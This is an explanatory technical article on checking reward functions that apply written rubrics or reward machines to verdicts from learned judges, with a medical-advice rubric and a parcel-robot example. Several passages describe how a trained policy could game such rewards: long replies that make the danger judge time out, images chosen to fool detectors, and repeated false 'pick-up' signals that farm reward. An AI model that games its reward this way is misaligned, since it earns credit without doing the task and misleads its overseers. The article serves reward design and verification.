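# What can still be checked in a reward built from written rules and learned judgements

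## Rewards that apply written rules to learned judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program called the reward function turns what happened into a number called the reward, and training changes the system to increase that number. The system's policy is how it chooses its next action. A robot's policy maps sensor readings to movements, while a language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next word.

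Some reward functions have two layers. The upper layer, the *rule skeleton*, is a rule that a person can read, such as a weighted checklist or a small flow chart. The lower layer supplies the rule's inputs, which are answers to yes/no questions such as "Is the light red?" or "Does this reply tell the patient to call an ambulance?" These answers may come from neural networks. A network that answers one of the questions is a *learned predicate*, and its answer, right or wrong, is a *verdict*.

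In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model by drawing sixteen answers to each question from it, having a second model score them, and then adjusting the first model to make the better-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment uses only the score, so if a bad answer scores well, training makes answers like it more common.

When a task takes many steps, its rewards have to be added up. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition, in which the best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted return. This return is a sum in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, for a fixed γ no greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, so a robot earns a higher return by delivering sooner.

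### Why write the reward as a rule

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that artificial agents have no built-in sense of reward, so someone has to program one. An alternative is to collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a network to predict which answer people prefer. Gunjal and colleagues object that such networks rely on surface features like length and formatting and need a great many comparisons. The output is also a number with no explanation. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list interpretability and control first among the reasons for using explicit criteria, because a designer can find out why an answer scored badly and change what counts.

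In robotics, the original motive of Toro Icarte and colleagues was instead to speed up learning. An agent that can see the two stages of "bring coffee to the office" can practise each one, while an agent whose reward is a black box must first complete the whole sequence by chance.

A written formula does not always produce the better model. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using the same kind of checklist. In one, a judge answered each criterion separately and a fixed weighted sum produced the reward. In the other, the judge received the whole checklist and returned a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the strongest results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe the fixed sums as more controllable but potentially brittle. The case for a formula therefore can't rest on performance alone. A large part of it is that people can inspect the formula, and the value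 of that depends on what inspection can establish.

### Example A: scoring a medical answer

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe the standard form in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A language model scores each criterion 1 if it judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not, and the reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns their points by avoiding them. In the data of Gunjal and colleagues, a rubric has 7 to 20 items, which a language model drafts from a reference answer and labels essential, important, optional or pitfall. For their explicit sum, they give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

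A smaller rubric will do for an example. Suppose someone writes that a tight pain has come on in the chest and left arm. A language-model judge reads the reply and answers four questions:

- g1 (weight 5): does the reply tell the person to call emergency services now?
- g2 (weight 3): does it ask about other symptoms and about current medicines?
- g3 (weight 2): does it explain in plain words why the pain is urgent?
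- v (the veto): does it contain dangerous advice, such as waiting until morning?

Each verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the reward is

R = (1 − v)(5g1 + 3g2 + 2g3)/10.

The rule gives a reply five points for sending the person to emergency care (g1), three for asking the right questions (g2) and two for the explanation (g3), then divides the total by ten. If the judge finds dangerous advice (v = 1), the reward is 0 regardless of the points. A reply that earns g1 and g3 but not g2, with no danger found, gets 0.7. The same reply with v = 1 gets 0. A reply with a yes on everything also gets 0, because a yes on v cancels the points earned by a yes on each g.

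Multiplying the rubric score by zero for dangerous advice removes the whole reward, while deducting points can leave part of it. With a five-point deduction, a reply that meets all three criteria but also tells the patient to wait until morning still scores 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on clinical rubrics, makes the general complaint that criteria in a weighted sum compensate for one another, so a model can miss the decision that matters and make up the points elsewhere. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also multiply the rubric score by the 0/1 verdicts on a set of special criteria, so that one violation removes the whole reward. Each of these criteria forbids a trick that the model has already used to raise its score.

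The formula is ordinary arithmetic on four yes/no inputs, so a reader could tabulate R for all sixteen combinations in a few minutes.

### Example B: a robot with a parcel

A delivery robot must pick up a parcel, later deliver it, and never cross a road on red. Scoring this takes memory, because a camera image of the robot at the customer's door doesn't show whether it collected the parcel earlier or ran a red light on the way.

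The rule starts from three *atomic propositions*, basic statements that are true or false at each step:

- p: the robot picks up the parcel.
- d: the robot delivers at the customer's door.
- r: the robot crosses on red.

A *reward machine* supplies the memory. It is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states, one of them active at any time, and a table that gives the next state and the reward for every combination of true propositions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with one initial state, one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure. The robot's machine has these three states and a fourth, "carrying".

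| Active state | What holds at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | r | Rejecting | 0 |
| Start | p, and not r | Carrying | 0 |
| Start | neither p nor r | Start | 0 |
| Carrying | r | Rejecting | 0 |
| Carrying | d, and not r | Accepting | 1 |
| Carrying | neither d nor r | Carrying | 0 |

The machine gives a reward of 1 when the robot completes a pick-up (p) and then a delivery (d), but ends the run with no reward if the robot ever crosses on red (r). Suppose a run has four steps: nothing happens, then p, then nothing, then d. The machine stays in Start, moves to Carrying, stays there, and moves to Accepting with a reward of 1. If r occurs at the third step, the run ends there with a reward of 0, whatever the robot does afterwards. The task is similar in structure to the running example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which an agent fetches coffee for an office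 without stepping on the decorations.

*Temporal logic* expresses the same task as one line. It extends ordinary "and" and "not" with operators for time. The robot's runs end, so the suitable variant is linear temporal logic over finite traces, where a trace is the list of which propositions held at each step. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give the exact meanings of its two time operators:

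- X φ ("next φ") is true at step i if there is a step i + 1 and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step k, no earlier than i and within the trace, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k.

With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the robot's task is

(¬r) U (p ∧ ¬r ∧ X((¬r) U (d ∧ ¬r))).

Under this rule, you can't cross on red at any step up to and including the one where you pick up the parcel, or from the next step up to and including the one where you deliver it.

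The "nor at that step" clauses are needed because "until" puts no condition on the step where the goal is reached. Without the extra ¬r, the robot could run a red light at the moment of pick-up and still satisfy the formula. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of several temporal logics, distinguishes a strong "next", which is false at the end of a trace, from a weak one, which is true there. The formula above uses the strong "next", because with the weak one a robot that picked up the parcel on the last step of its run would satisfy the formula without delivering anything.

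Over a complete run, the machine gives a reward of 1 exactly when the formula is true. Neither covers what happens after the parcel arrives, so the English rule "never cross on red" has become "never cross on red before delivery". Someone who reads either one closely can catch this without running the robot.

### Where the yes and the no come from

The test for a red light is in the *labelling function*, not in the table or the formula. This function takes what happened in the environment and returns the set of atomic propositions that hold. In example A, the judge does the corresponding job, taking a question and a reply as input.

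For years researchers could take the labelling function for granted. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a common assumption that the simulator provides it. For example, the program that draws a simulated traffic light already stores the light's colour. According to Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, nearly all deep-learning work with formal task languages has relied on hand-made labelling of this sort. They argue that without some link to the world, a specification is meaningless to the agent, like a boss's instruction to "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*".

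*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes the case of a self-driving car at a junction. Engineers can write the car's desired behaviour in temporal logic, but the car has to use cameras and laser sensors, which may be noisy or obstructed, to work out whether a pedestrian is crossing or what colour the light is. The formal languages allow a neural network to make these judgements. In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), for instance, an atomic predicate may be any function from states to true or false, including a trained classifier.

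In mathematics or programming, a reward can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. Medical advice, for example about chest pain, has no answer key. Many different replies are good, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that their quality depends on several things, including factual correctness, completeness and safety. Whether a reply "tells the person to call emergency services now" depends on its meaning, so a keyword search would accept some replies that don't say this and reject some that do. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model grades each reply against a list of criteria written for the prompt, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met.

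The best evidence for keeping a written rule, even when a neural network has to judge anyway, comes from robotics. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) as the labelling function for reward machines. It compared this with giving the same model the full task description and having it reward overall success or progress. The reward machine did better on all twelve simulated tasks. On "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", its policies succeeded every time, compared with 14% of the time with the overall-success judge. On placing a cube in a drawer, the figures were 87% and 2%. Part of the reason is that no single image in the triangle task shows which triangles the agent has already visited, so the reward machine has to keep track of them.

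The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because people wrote the propositions and the machines for the training runs, and Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured the vision model's error rates on labelled examples so that the reward could allow for them. Without that allowance, even a good rule can do worse than the overall-success judge, which uses no rule. When they had the reward treat every verdict as correct, success was still 84% on the cube task but only 59% on "open both the drawer and the window", below the judge's 73% (though the judge's results varied widely between runs). With the allowance for errors, success rose to 98%.

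Gunjal and colleagues report a related benefit for text. They showed judges of several sizes pairs of medical answers, each made up of an answer practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version of it. Judges given the rubric picked the approved answer more often at every size, and the smallest judges gained most. A small judge that answers narrow questions is useful when training requires many verdicts, because it takes less compute to run.

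The learned judgements can still be wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues call the assumption of a perfect labelling function a key limitation, because sensors and AI models seldom detect events perfectly. Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mining robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. One cell holds worthless iron pyrite, which the robot's model rates as 60% likely to be gold. If the system treats that rating as a yes, the reward machine moves to its "has gold" state even though the robot has no gold. The machine then applies every later rule correctly, but from the wrong state.

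In example A, anyone can prove that R = 0 whenever v = 1, and the proof holds whichever network supplies v. It does not show that the network will assign v = 1 to a dangerous reply. When a neural network supplies g1 or r, which checks on the reward are still meaningful to the engineer who wrote the rule, and which are meaningful to the patient who reads the reply or the driver who meets the robot at a junction?

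## Separating claims about the rules from claims about the world

A check on this kind of reward starts with a sketch of how the number comes about:

real behaviour → verdicts → reward

The learned predicates turn a reply into values such as v, and the written rules then turn those values into the reward R. The checker works out which of these two steps each claim about the reward covers. "R = 0 whenever v = 1" covers only the second step, while "a reply with dangerous advice gets 0" covers both.

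A *skeleton guarantee* is a property proved for every possible sequence or combination of verdicts. A *semantic guarantee* is a property of the real behaviour or text, and it holds only if the verdicts are right in the ways that matter to the particular claim. In example A, the claim that dangerous replies get 0 can be false only if the judge misses a danger. It remains true even if the judge gets g1, g2 and g3 wrong and vetoes harmless replies.

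An experiment by Parac and Ardon isolates the first step. They trained a simulated robot arm to close a drawer and a window and then lock both, once with labels from a vision-language model and once with the true labels. The reward machine and the reward calculation stayed the same. The arm succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with the true labels, because the model was bad at recognising a closed drawer or window. Any proof about the reward machine was equally valid in both cases.

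Proofs about ordinary software also rest on assumptions. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) gives an example from aircraft software. Engineers use CompCert, a compiler proven to preserve a program's meaning, but the proof doesn't cover source code with undefined behaviour, so they check for that with a second tool, Astrée. No such tool exists for the judge in example A because nobody has a formal definition of dangerous medical advice, so people have to measure the judge instead.

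### Why a proof about verdicts holds for any network

At each step, the robot's detectors give a yes-or-no verdict on each of p, d and r, so there are eight possible combinations. A run of four steps therefore has 8⁴ = 4,096 possible verdict sequences. A property of these sequences is the set of sequences that have it. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) defines linear-time properties this way, but for infinite sequences.

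The *transfer principle* is that a property which holds for every possible verdict sequence holds whatever network produces the verdicts. The proof takes four lines:

1. Let V be the set of all possible verdict sequences, and P the set of those with the property. (P may include conditions on the reward, since the skeleton fixes the reward once the verdicts are in.)
2. Someone has proved that every sequence in V has the property, so V ⊆ P.
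3. Let N be the set of sequences that one particular network can produce, over everything it might ever see. The network can only output permitted verdicts, so N ⊆ V.
4. Therefore N ⊆ P.

The same argument works for example A, with sixteen verdict combinations in place of the sequences. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses the same test for computer systems in general. A system satisfies a property of this type if every possible execution of the system is in the property.

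The proof holds however accurate the detectors are, even for a network with random weights. After a million runs of finding camera angles that fool the detectors, a policy may well get a false yes on d, but it still can't earn reward for a run with a yes on r before the yes on d.

This approach produces some false alarms. Urban and Miné describe the same tradeoff in program analysers, which examine a larger set of behaviours than the program has. Whatever holds for the larger set holds for the program, but a failure may come from a behaviour that never occurs. Suppose an engineer tries to prove that no run earns its reward in two steps. The proof fails because a yes on p followed immediately by a yes on d earns 1. A real robot needs longer to reach the door, but a faulty detector could produce this sequence, so it is worth testing on the detectors before anyone dismisses it.

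### Claims that do not carry over

"The task is achievable" is a claim that something *can* happen. In example B, V certainly contains a sequence that earns 1, but N may not. If the detector for d never fires in the dark, no night-time run gets a reward, however well the robot delivers. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, the requirement that from every starting state some execution terminates. The requirement fails if the terminating executions are removed. They show that narrowing a system's behaviour is safe for exactly those properties that, when they hold for a set, also hold for all its subsets.

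Averages don't necessarily carry over either, for the same reason. The mean reward over the sixteen combinations in example A is 0.25, but if the judge never returns v = 1, only eight combinations are left and their mean is 0.5. Claims about every *pair* of verdict combinations, such as "changing g1 from no to yes never lowers R", do carry over because a smaller set contains no new pairs.

A proof may also depend on a fact about the world. In their work on noisy reward machines, Li and colleagues describe a task in which a car must fetch a package and return home without running a red light. To keep the machine's transition conditions short, they assume that no two propositions are ever true together. This assumption is reasonable when the package, the home and the traffic light are in different places. But a detector could report the package and a red-light crossing in the same image. Two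 transitions would then apply at once, and the machine would no longer have a single next state. The parcel robot's table avoids this with its "and not r" conditions, which look redundant if you think only about real parcels and roads.

"Red and green are never both true" is a fact of the same sort. It is true of a working traffic light, but if each colour has its own network, both networks can output yes. The engineer can add that combination to V and decide what the rules should do with it, or use one network that outputs a single colour. When Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a detector, they asked it for the colour of a cell in one word, so the answer couldn't be both red and green.

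Facts about the world can also help correct verdicts. Parac and Ardon build in constraints such as "a drawer must be unlocked before it can be open", so that a mistaken verdict of "open" on a locked drawer doesn't move the machine forward. A version that kept probabilities over the machine's states but lacked these constraints reached 49% on the drawer-and-window task, compared with 98% for the full method. But any claim about the reward then depends on every constraint being true, and a drawer with a broken lock would violate the drawer constraint.

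Ordinary language causes the most trouble because the change is easy to miss. Someone proves that the machine gives reward only at a step with a yes on d, then reports that "the robot is rewarded only for delivery", which presents a verdict as a fact. Using letters makes this mistake easier. Example B introduced d as "the robot delivers at the customer's door", and the letter stays the same when a network starts deciding whether d is true. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Drew McDermott warned AI researchers in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what the programmer hopes a piece of code does.

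Li and colleagues trained cars that had only a forward-facing camera, so they couldn't see the traffic light when reversing through a junction. Because the light is red less than half the time, a detector forced to give a yes or no answers "no violation" when the light is out of view. Cars trained with this detector often reversed through on red. The training reward came from the true labels, and the detector only kept track of the car's progress. If the reward had used the detector too, the claim "running a red light lowers the reward" would have been false for all these crossings, even though the theorem about verdicts would still have been true.

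One remedy is to write down what each letter refers to in the world, separately from the network that detects it. Software engineers call such a description a *designation*. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page based on a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. The designation for d might be "the parcel is in the customer's hands or on the doorstep, and the robot has let go". This makes the difference between "a yes on d" and "a delivery" visible, and a claim has to use one or the other.

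### The claims for both examples

| Example | Claim | Kind | What proves or supports it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R is between 0 and 1 | Skeleton | Working out all sixteen combinations | A combination with R outside the range |
| A | R = 0 whenever v = 1 | Skeleton | The factor (1 − v) | A combination with v = 1 and R above 0 |
| A | A reply with dangerous advice gets 0 | Semantic | The factor (1 − v), plus measurements of how often the judge misses danger | One dangerous reply that scores above 0 |
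| A | A reply can earn the full 1 | Can happen | One real reply that does | Proof that the judge never gives three yeses and no veto together |
| B | Exactly one row applies at each step until the run ends | Skeleton | Checking eight combinations in Start and eight in Carrying | A combination that fits two rows or none |
| B | The machine pays only on a yes on d, after an earlier yes on p and with no yes on r so far | Skeleton | Following the table from Start | A paid verdict sequence without this pattern |
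| B | The robot gets paid only for delivering the parcel | Semantic | The payment pattern in the table, plus measurements of false yeses on p and d | A paid run with no delivery |
| B | The robot never gets paid after crossing on red | Semantic | The payment pattern in the table, plus measurements of missed red crossings | A red crossing, then a payment |
| B | The task is achievable | Can happen | One real run that the machine pays | Proof that no real run produces a paid sequence |

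A single real counterexample can refute a semantic guarantee, but good examples can't prove one, however many there are. The best available support is an error rate with a stated uncertainty. One success is enough to prove a claim that something can happen, while even a thousand failed attempts only make it doubtful.

### What the rules need from a predicate

The transfer principle relies on only one fact about the network, that it outputs permitted verdicts, and somebody has to make that true. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), argues that the boundary between a network and a set of rules needs a written specification of what the outputs mean, what period they cover and what happens when the network can't determine an answer. It also states that the specification guarantees nothing by itself.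 For a reward, the specification should settle at least four things.

A claim about the rules should list the judge's allowed outputs. Suppose the judge in example A rates danger from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, and the rating goes straight into the formula as v. The safest reply has v = 1 and gets a reward of 0. At v = 2, a reply that meets all three criteria gets −1, while one that meets none gets 0, so meeting a criterion now lowers the reward. R is also no longer guaranteed to be between 0 and 1.

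A score between 0 and 1 causes fewer problems, because R stays in range and meeting a criterion never lowers it. But the veto can now remove only part of the reward. With v = 0.3, a reply that meets every criterion keeps a reward of 0.7, so the claim "Any danger verdict removes the whole reward" no longer holds.

Free scores cause a different problem in a reward machine, whose table has no row for "p is 0.7". Parac and Ardon use scores for one part of their reward, an estimate of how close the agent is to the next transition. They take the lower of two scores for "and" and the higher for "or". On some tasks the "and" rule overestimated progress and sometimes gave a misleading reward. For example, an agent looking for a red circle may be close to a red triangle and a blue circle, which gives high scores for both "red" and "circle" with no red circle nearby. The rule can also give a contradiction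 a positive score. If p and not-p both score 0.5, then "p and not p" scores 0.5 too, so a transition that can never fire under yes/no verdicts looks half complete. A fixed cut-off, such as "yes at 0.5 or above", turns the score back into a verdict and restores the skeleton guarantees. The cut-off then counts as part of the predicate.

The specification should also state a default for timeouts and answers that the program can't parse. Without one, R has no value when an answer is missing, and the claim "every reply gets a reward between 0 and 1" is false. If the default is always "no", a reply loses five points when g1 is missing but escapes the veto when v is missing. A policy could then earn more reward by writing replies so long that the judge times out on the danger question. If a missing v counts as "yes" instead, it is still guaranteed that no reply earns points until the judge has cleared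 it.

Neither default for r works well for the robot. Defaulting to "no" lets it cross whenever the camera fails, and defaulting to "yes" ends the run at every glitch. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the component report "unknown" instead. Each proposition then has three possible answers, so the table must cover 27 combinations per state instead of eight, and the engineer has to prove the guarantees again for the larger table.

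The third item is a fixed model version and prompt. Changing the judge leaves most skeleton guarantees intact, since they hold for any network, but it breaks any guarantee that the same reply will get the same reward each time. Equal verdicts always give equal rewards, but equal replies do so only if the judge repeats its verdicts. That also requires fixed sampling settings, because a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently. Gunjal and colleagues' training compares sixteen answers to each question, and changing the judge halfway through would favour some answers merely because of the order in which they were scored. Error rates would also have to be measured again for the new judge.

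The specification has to name the network that supplies the verdicts. Parac and Ardon found it impractical to query the vision-language model at every step of live training, so they used a smaller classifier trained on its labels. The error rate of those verdicts therefore has to be measured on the classifier.

Finally, the specification should state how much of the history the predicate uses and whether its verdicts can be revised later. Suppose the robot's detector processes one image at a time and misses the pick-up at step 2. The machine stays in Start and gives no reward when the parcel arrives. Later, a second pass over the whole video finds the pick-up and corrects the label. The temporal-logic formula is true of the corrected sequence, but the reward was 0, so the guarantee that the machine gives a reward of 1 exactly when the formula is true fails for this run. That guarantee requires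 the machine and the formula to use the same sequence of verdicts.

A longer sequence of images isn't always better. Parac and Ardon cite evidence that vision-language models tend to score an image higher just because it comes later in a sequence, so they leave the memory to the reward machine. But a single image can leave out what the question is about, as it left out the light when the car reversed through the junction, and no rule about verdicts can make up for that.

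## Checking a reward machine or temporal-logic formula whose inputs are learned

An engineer can check the parcel robot's reward machine before anyone has trained a detector for p, d or r. At each step the machine reads a *label set*, the set of propositions with a yes verdict. There are eight possible label sets and only two states in which the run continues, so a short program can try all 16 combinations. However, Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine can't, for example, count how many times an agent has reached a place, since an unlimited count needs more than a fixed number of states.

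### Exactly one row for each label set

The program takes Start and Carrying in turn, goes through the label sets and counts the table rows whose condition holds. The count must be one every time.

| Label set | Next state from Start | Next state from Carrying |
|---|---|---|
| {} | Start | Carrying |
| {p} | Carrying | Carrying |
| {d} | Start | Accepting, reward 1 |
| {p, d} | Carrying | Accepting, reward 1 |
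| Any of the four sets with r | Rejecting | Rejecting |

All 16 cases pass, so every verdict sequence has one path through the machine and one total reward. Anyone who replays the same log will get the same total, but the path may differ from what the robot did.

The number of label sets doubles with each new proposition, so 20 propositions give more than a million per state. For a machine of that size, the engineer can use a logic solver to check whether any two row conditions from the same state can both hold, and whether all the conditions from one state can fail together. Safety engineers routinely run such checks. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports using the tool FDR to confirm that a safety controller with 209 states and 415 transitions is deterministic and can't get stuck.

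A catch-all row weakens the check. In the traffic-light machine of Li and colleagues, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward when no condition holds, so some row always applies. If an engineer with such a row forgets the red-light condition in Carrying, {r} falls into the catch-all, the count is still one, and the check misses the mistake. It helps to print and read the label sets that fall into the catch-all. In example B, one of them is {d} in Start, a delivery with no pick-up before it, and someone should decide whether ignoring it is right.

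### Unreachable and dead states

This check takes two searches. The first follows every transition forwards from Start, and any state it misses is unreachable. In example B it finds all four states. The second follows transitions backwards from Accepting, and any non-terminal state it misses is dead, which means a robot that gets there goes on acting with no chance of success. In example B this search finds Carrying and then Start, so Rejecting is the only state from which a run can't succeed, as the engineer intended.

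The result means that some verdict sequence reaches each state, though the robot and its detectors may never produce that sequence.

### The most a run can earn

Let V_k(u) be the most that a run can still earn from state u in at most k steps. Set V_0(u) = 0 everywhere, keep the terminal states at 0, and compute

V_{k+1}(u) = max(0, max over label sets σ of [reward(u, σ) + V_k(next(u, σ))]).

In example B, the value of Carrying is 1 after one round, and the value of Start is 1 after two. The values don't change after that, so no verdict sequence earns more than 1. No sequence earns less than 0, because every reward in the table is 0 or 1.

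Suppose an engineer wants the robot to hold on to the parcel. The engineer reads p as "has the parcel" instead of "picks up the parcel", and adds a row to Carrying that keeps the machine in that state and gives a reward of 0.1 when p is true and both d and r are false.

| Round | Start, original | Carrying, original | Start, faulty | Carrying, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
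| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A path through four states that never repeats a state has at most three transitions. If the values still rise in round 4, the best path must repeat a state and gain from doing so. Tracing back from the maximum gives the loop, which is a repeated yes on p in Carrying.

With perfect detectors, the robot could exploit this row only by repeatedly putting the parcel down and picking it up again. If the p detector fires whenever it sees a parcel on the robot, the robot can park and collect 0.1 for a false positive at every step. After 500 steps, the robot has earned 50, compared with 1 for a delivery. Moving the 0.1 to the transition from Start to Carrying solves the problem, because the machine never returns to Start. A run can then earn at most 1.1.

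The engineer should run this check without discounting, because with a discount factor below 1 the values always converge, even when there is a loop. At γ = 0.99 the value of the faulty loop converges to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, which is easy to overlook in a large table.

Checking a bound on the total reward can also miss a problem with timing. The traffic-light machine of Li and colleagues gives a reward of 1 for collecting the package and 1 for coming home, and applies the penalty for a red-light crossing only when the car gets home. If the penalty is larger than the reward for coming home, a car that has run the light gets the most reward by staying out. A search for paths that contain a red-light crossing (r) but never reach the penalty would find this problem.

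### Does the formula say anything, and does the machine agree with it?

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) describes reward machines as roughly defining how to give rewards, and formal specifications as defining what to give them for. A project with both can check one against the other. According to *Skill Machines* (2022), formulas over finite traces convert to reward machines that give a reward of 1 on accepting transitions and 0 otherwise. Toro Icarte and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Camacho and colleagues with making the case for automatic translation.

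For example B the translation is short enough to do by hand. Call the last leg of the task L and the whole task W:

L = (¬r) U (d ∧ ¬r)

W = (¬r) U (p ∧ ¬r ∧ X L)

The method is to read one label set and work out what the rest of the run must satisfy. Starting from W:

- With r, nothing that follows can help, so the result is false.
- With p and not r, the rest must satisfy L or W. Any run that satisfies W also satisfies L, so this simplifies to L.
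- With neither, the rest must satisfy W.

From L, a label set containing r gives false, one containing d but not r gives true, and any other gives L again. The four results W, L, true and false behave exactly like Start, Carrying, Accepting and Rejecting, respectively.

A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one run makes it true. W is satisfiable because a search of the translated machine finds a run that satisfies it, {p} followed by {d}. If no run satisfied W, the reward would never be given. The run {r} does not satisfy W, so W does not reward every run either.

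A formula can pass both tests and still contain a condition that never affects whether a run passes. To look for one, the program replaces each condition in turn with "true" and searches for a run that passes only after the change.

| Condition removed from W | A run that then passes |
|---|---|
| No red crossing before the pick-up | {r}, {p}, {d} |
| The pick-up | {}, {d} |
| No red crossing at the pick-up | {p, r}, {d} |
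| No red crossing between pick-up and delivery | {p}, {r}, {d} |
| The delivery | {p}, {} |
| No red crossing at the delivery | {p}, {d, r} |

Every removal lets in a run that should fail, so all six conditions matter.

A related problem is *vacuity*, where a run satisfies a rule for a trivial reason. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies the rule "every pick-up is followed by a delivery". Judged by the detectors' verdicts, every run in which the p detector fails to fire satisfies it too. To detect this, the engineer replaces "followed by a delivery" with "false", which turns the rule into "there is no pick-up". Any run that satisfies this stricter rule satisfies the original vacuously. If most of the rewarded runs in a log are of this kind, either the robot is idle or the detector is broken, and the engineer can't tell which from the log alone. W doesn't have this weakness, because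 no run can satisfy it once p or d is replaced with "false".

To compare two machines, the program runs them side by side on the same label sets, starting from their initial states. It tries all eight label sets from each pair of states it reaches and reports the first difference in reward. The hand-written table and the machine translated from W reach four pairs of states, and their rewards never differ, which proves that the table gives a reward of 1 exactly when W is true of the verdicts. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows more generally that any reward machine can be converted to an ordinary automaton with one extra state, and that the length of the search is bounded when two machines disagree on a sequence that can occur in a given environment.

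The same search is useful whenever someone edits the rules. If a new version leaves out "no red crossing at the pick-up", the search returns {p, r}, {d} as a shortest run on which the versions differ. An inclusion check finds differences in only one direction, such as runs that the new version rewards and the old one doesn't. If the edit was meant to make the rules stricter, there should be no such runs.

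Even if the formula and the table agree, they may not describe the intended task. Example runs can help check this. Parac and colleagues call a machine valid for a run if it ends in the accepting state when the run succeeded, in the rejecting state when the run has failed for good, and in neither when the run is unfinished. People can sort a few dozen real runs into these three groups. If they also record the true label sets, a mismatch points to a fault in the rules rather than the detectors.

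Translating a formula into a reward machine is harder for tasks that never end. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a translation that preserves the best policies, using long-run average reward, but its machines take the environment's actual states and actions as input. It cites an earlier proof that no such translation exists for machines that take only labels. That proof applies to a skeleton whose only inputs are verdicts, which is a good reason to give the robot's task an end.

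### Which errors can produce an undeserved reward

An engineer can tell from the *polarity* of a proposition whether a yes on it can only help or only hurt. In W, p and d never appear under a "not", and every r appears under exactly one. With "and", "next" and "until", making the parts true at more steps can't turn the whole from true to false. So an extra yes on p or d can never turn a rewarded run into an unrewarded one, and an extra yes on r can never do the reverse.

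If there is no formula, you can get the same answer from the machine. Its states, ranked from worst to best, are Rejecting, Start, Carrying and Accepting. For every state and label set, adding p or d, or removing r, must never lead to a lower-ranked next state. On the same label set, a higher-ranked state must also never move to a worse state than a lower-ranked state does. The table of 16 cases passes both tests.

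Polarity makes a one-sided guarantee possible. Assume that

- the p detector gives no false positives,
- the d detector gives no false positives,
- the r detector gives no false negatives.

Then the machine never pays 1 for a failed or unsafe delivery. The proof follows one paid run:

1. The machine paid, so there was a yes on p at some step i, a yes on d at a later step j, and no yes on r at any step up to j.
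2. The p and d detectors give no false positives, so the robot really picked up the parcel at step i and really delivered it at step j.
3. If the robot had crossed on red at any step up to j, the r detector would have given a yes there. It gave none, so the robot didn't cross.

Each of the three detectors can make two kinds of error, which gives six types, and only three of these appear in the proof. The other three are a missed pick-up, a missed delivery and a false alarm about a red light. They can leave a good run without reward, which slows training and may even stop it, but they can't make the proved claim false. The claim "every good run earns 1" depends on exactly these three.

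The three assumptions can be narrowed further. The machine uses p only in Start and d only in Carrying, so a false yes on either matters only in that state. A tester with limited time should look for false yeses on d in images where the robot is carrying something, or where the p detector reports that it is. The r assumption is especially hard to meet when the robot can't see the light, as with the reversing cars of Li and colleagues.

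Small edits can change which errors matter. Suppose a new rule sends the machine from Carrying to Rejecting on another yes on p, so that the robot may pick up only once. A yes on p then helps in Start but hurts in Carrying. A missed second pick-up now leads to an undeserved reward, so four error types matter instead of three. Under the requirement "every pick-up is followed by a delivery", a yes on p can only hurt, so the dangerous error is a missed pick-up.

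The guarantee depends on strict assumptions. A single false yes on d in a million images breaks them, and a policy in training can earn more reward by finding the image that causes this error.

### Label sets that the real world rules out

Suppose the engineer reasons that a robot does only one of these things at a time, and writes shorter conditions. The Start state has one row each for r, p and anything else, and the Carrying state has one row each for r, d and anything else. If each step has at most one yes, each state has four possible label sets, and all eight cases pass.

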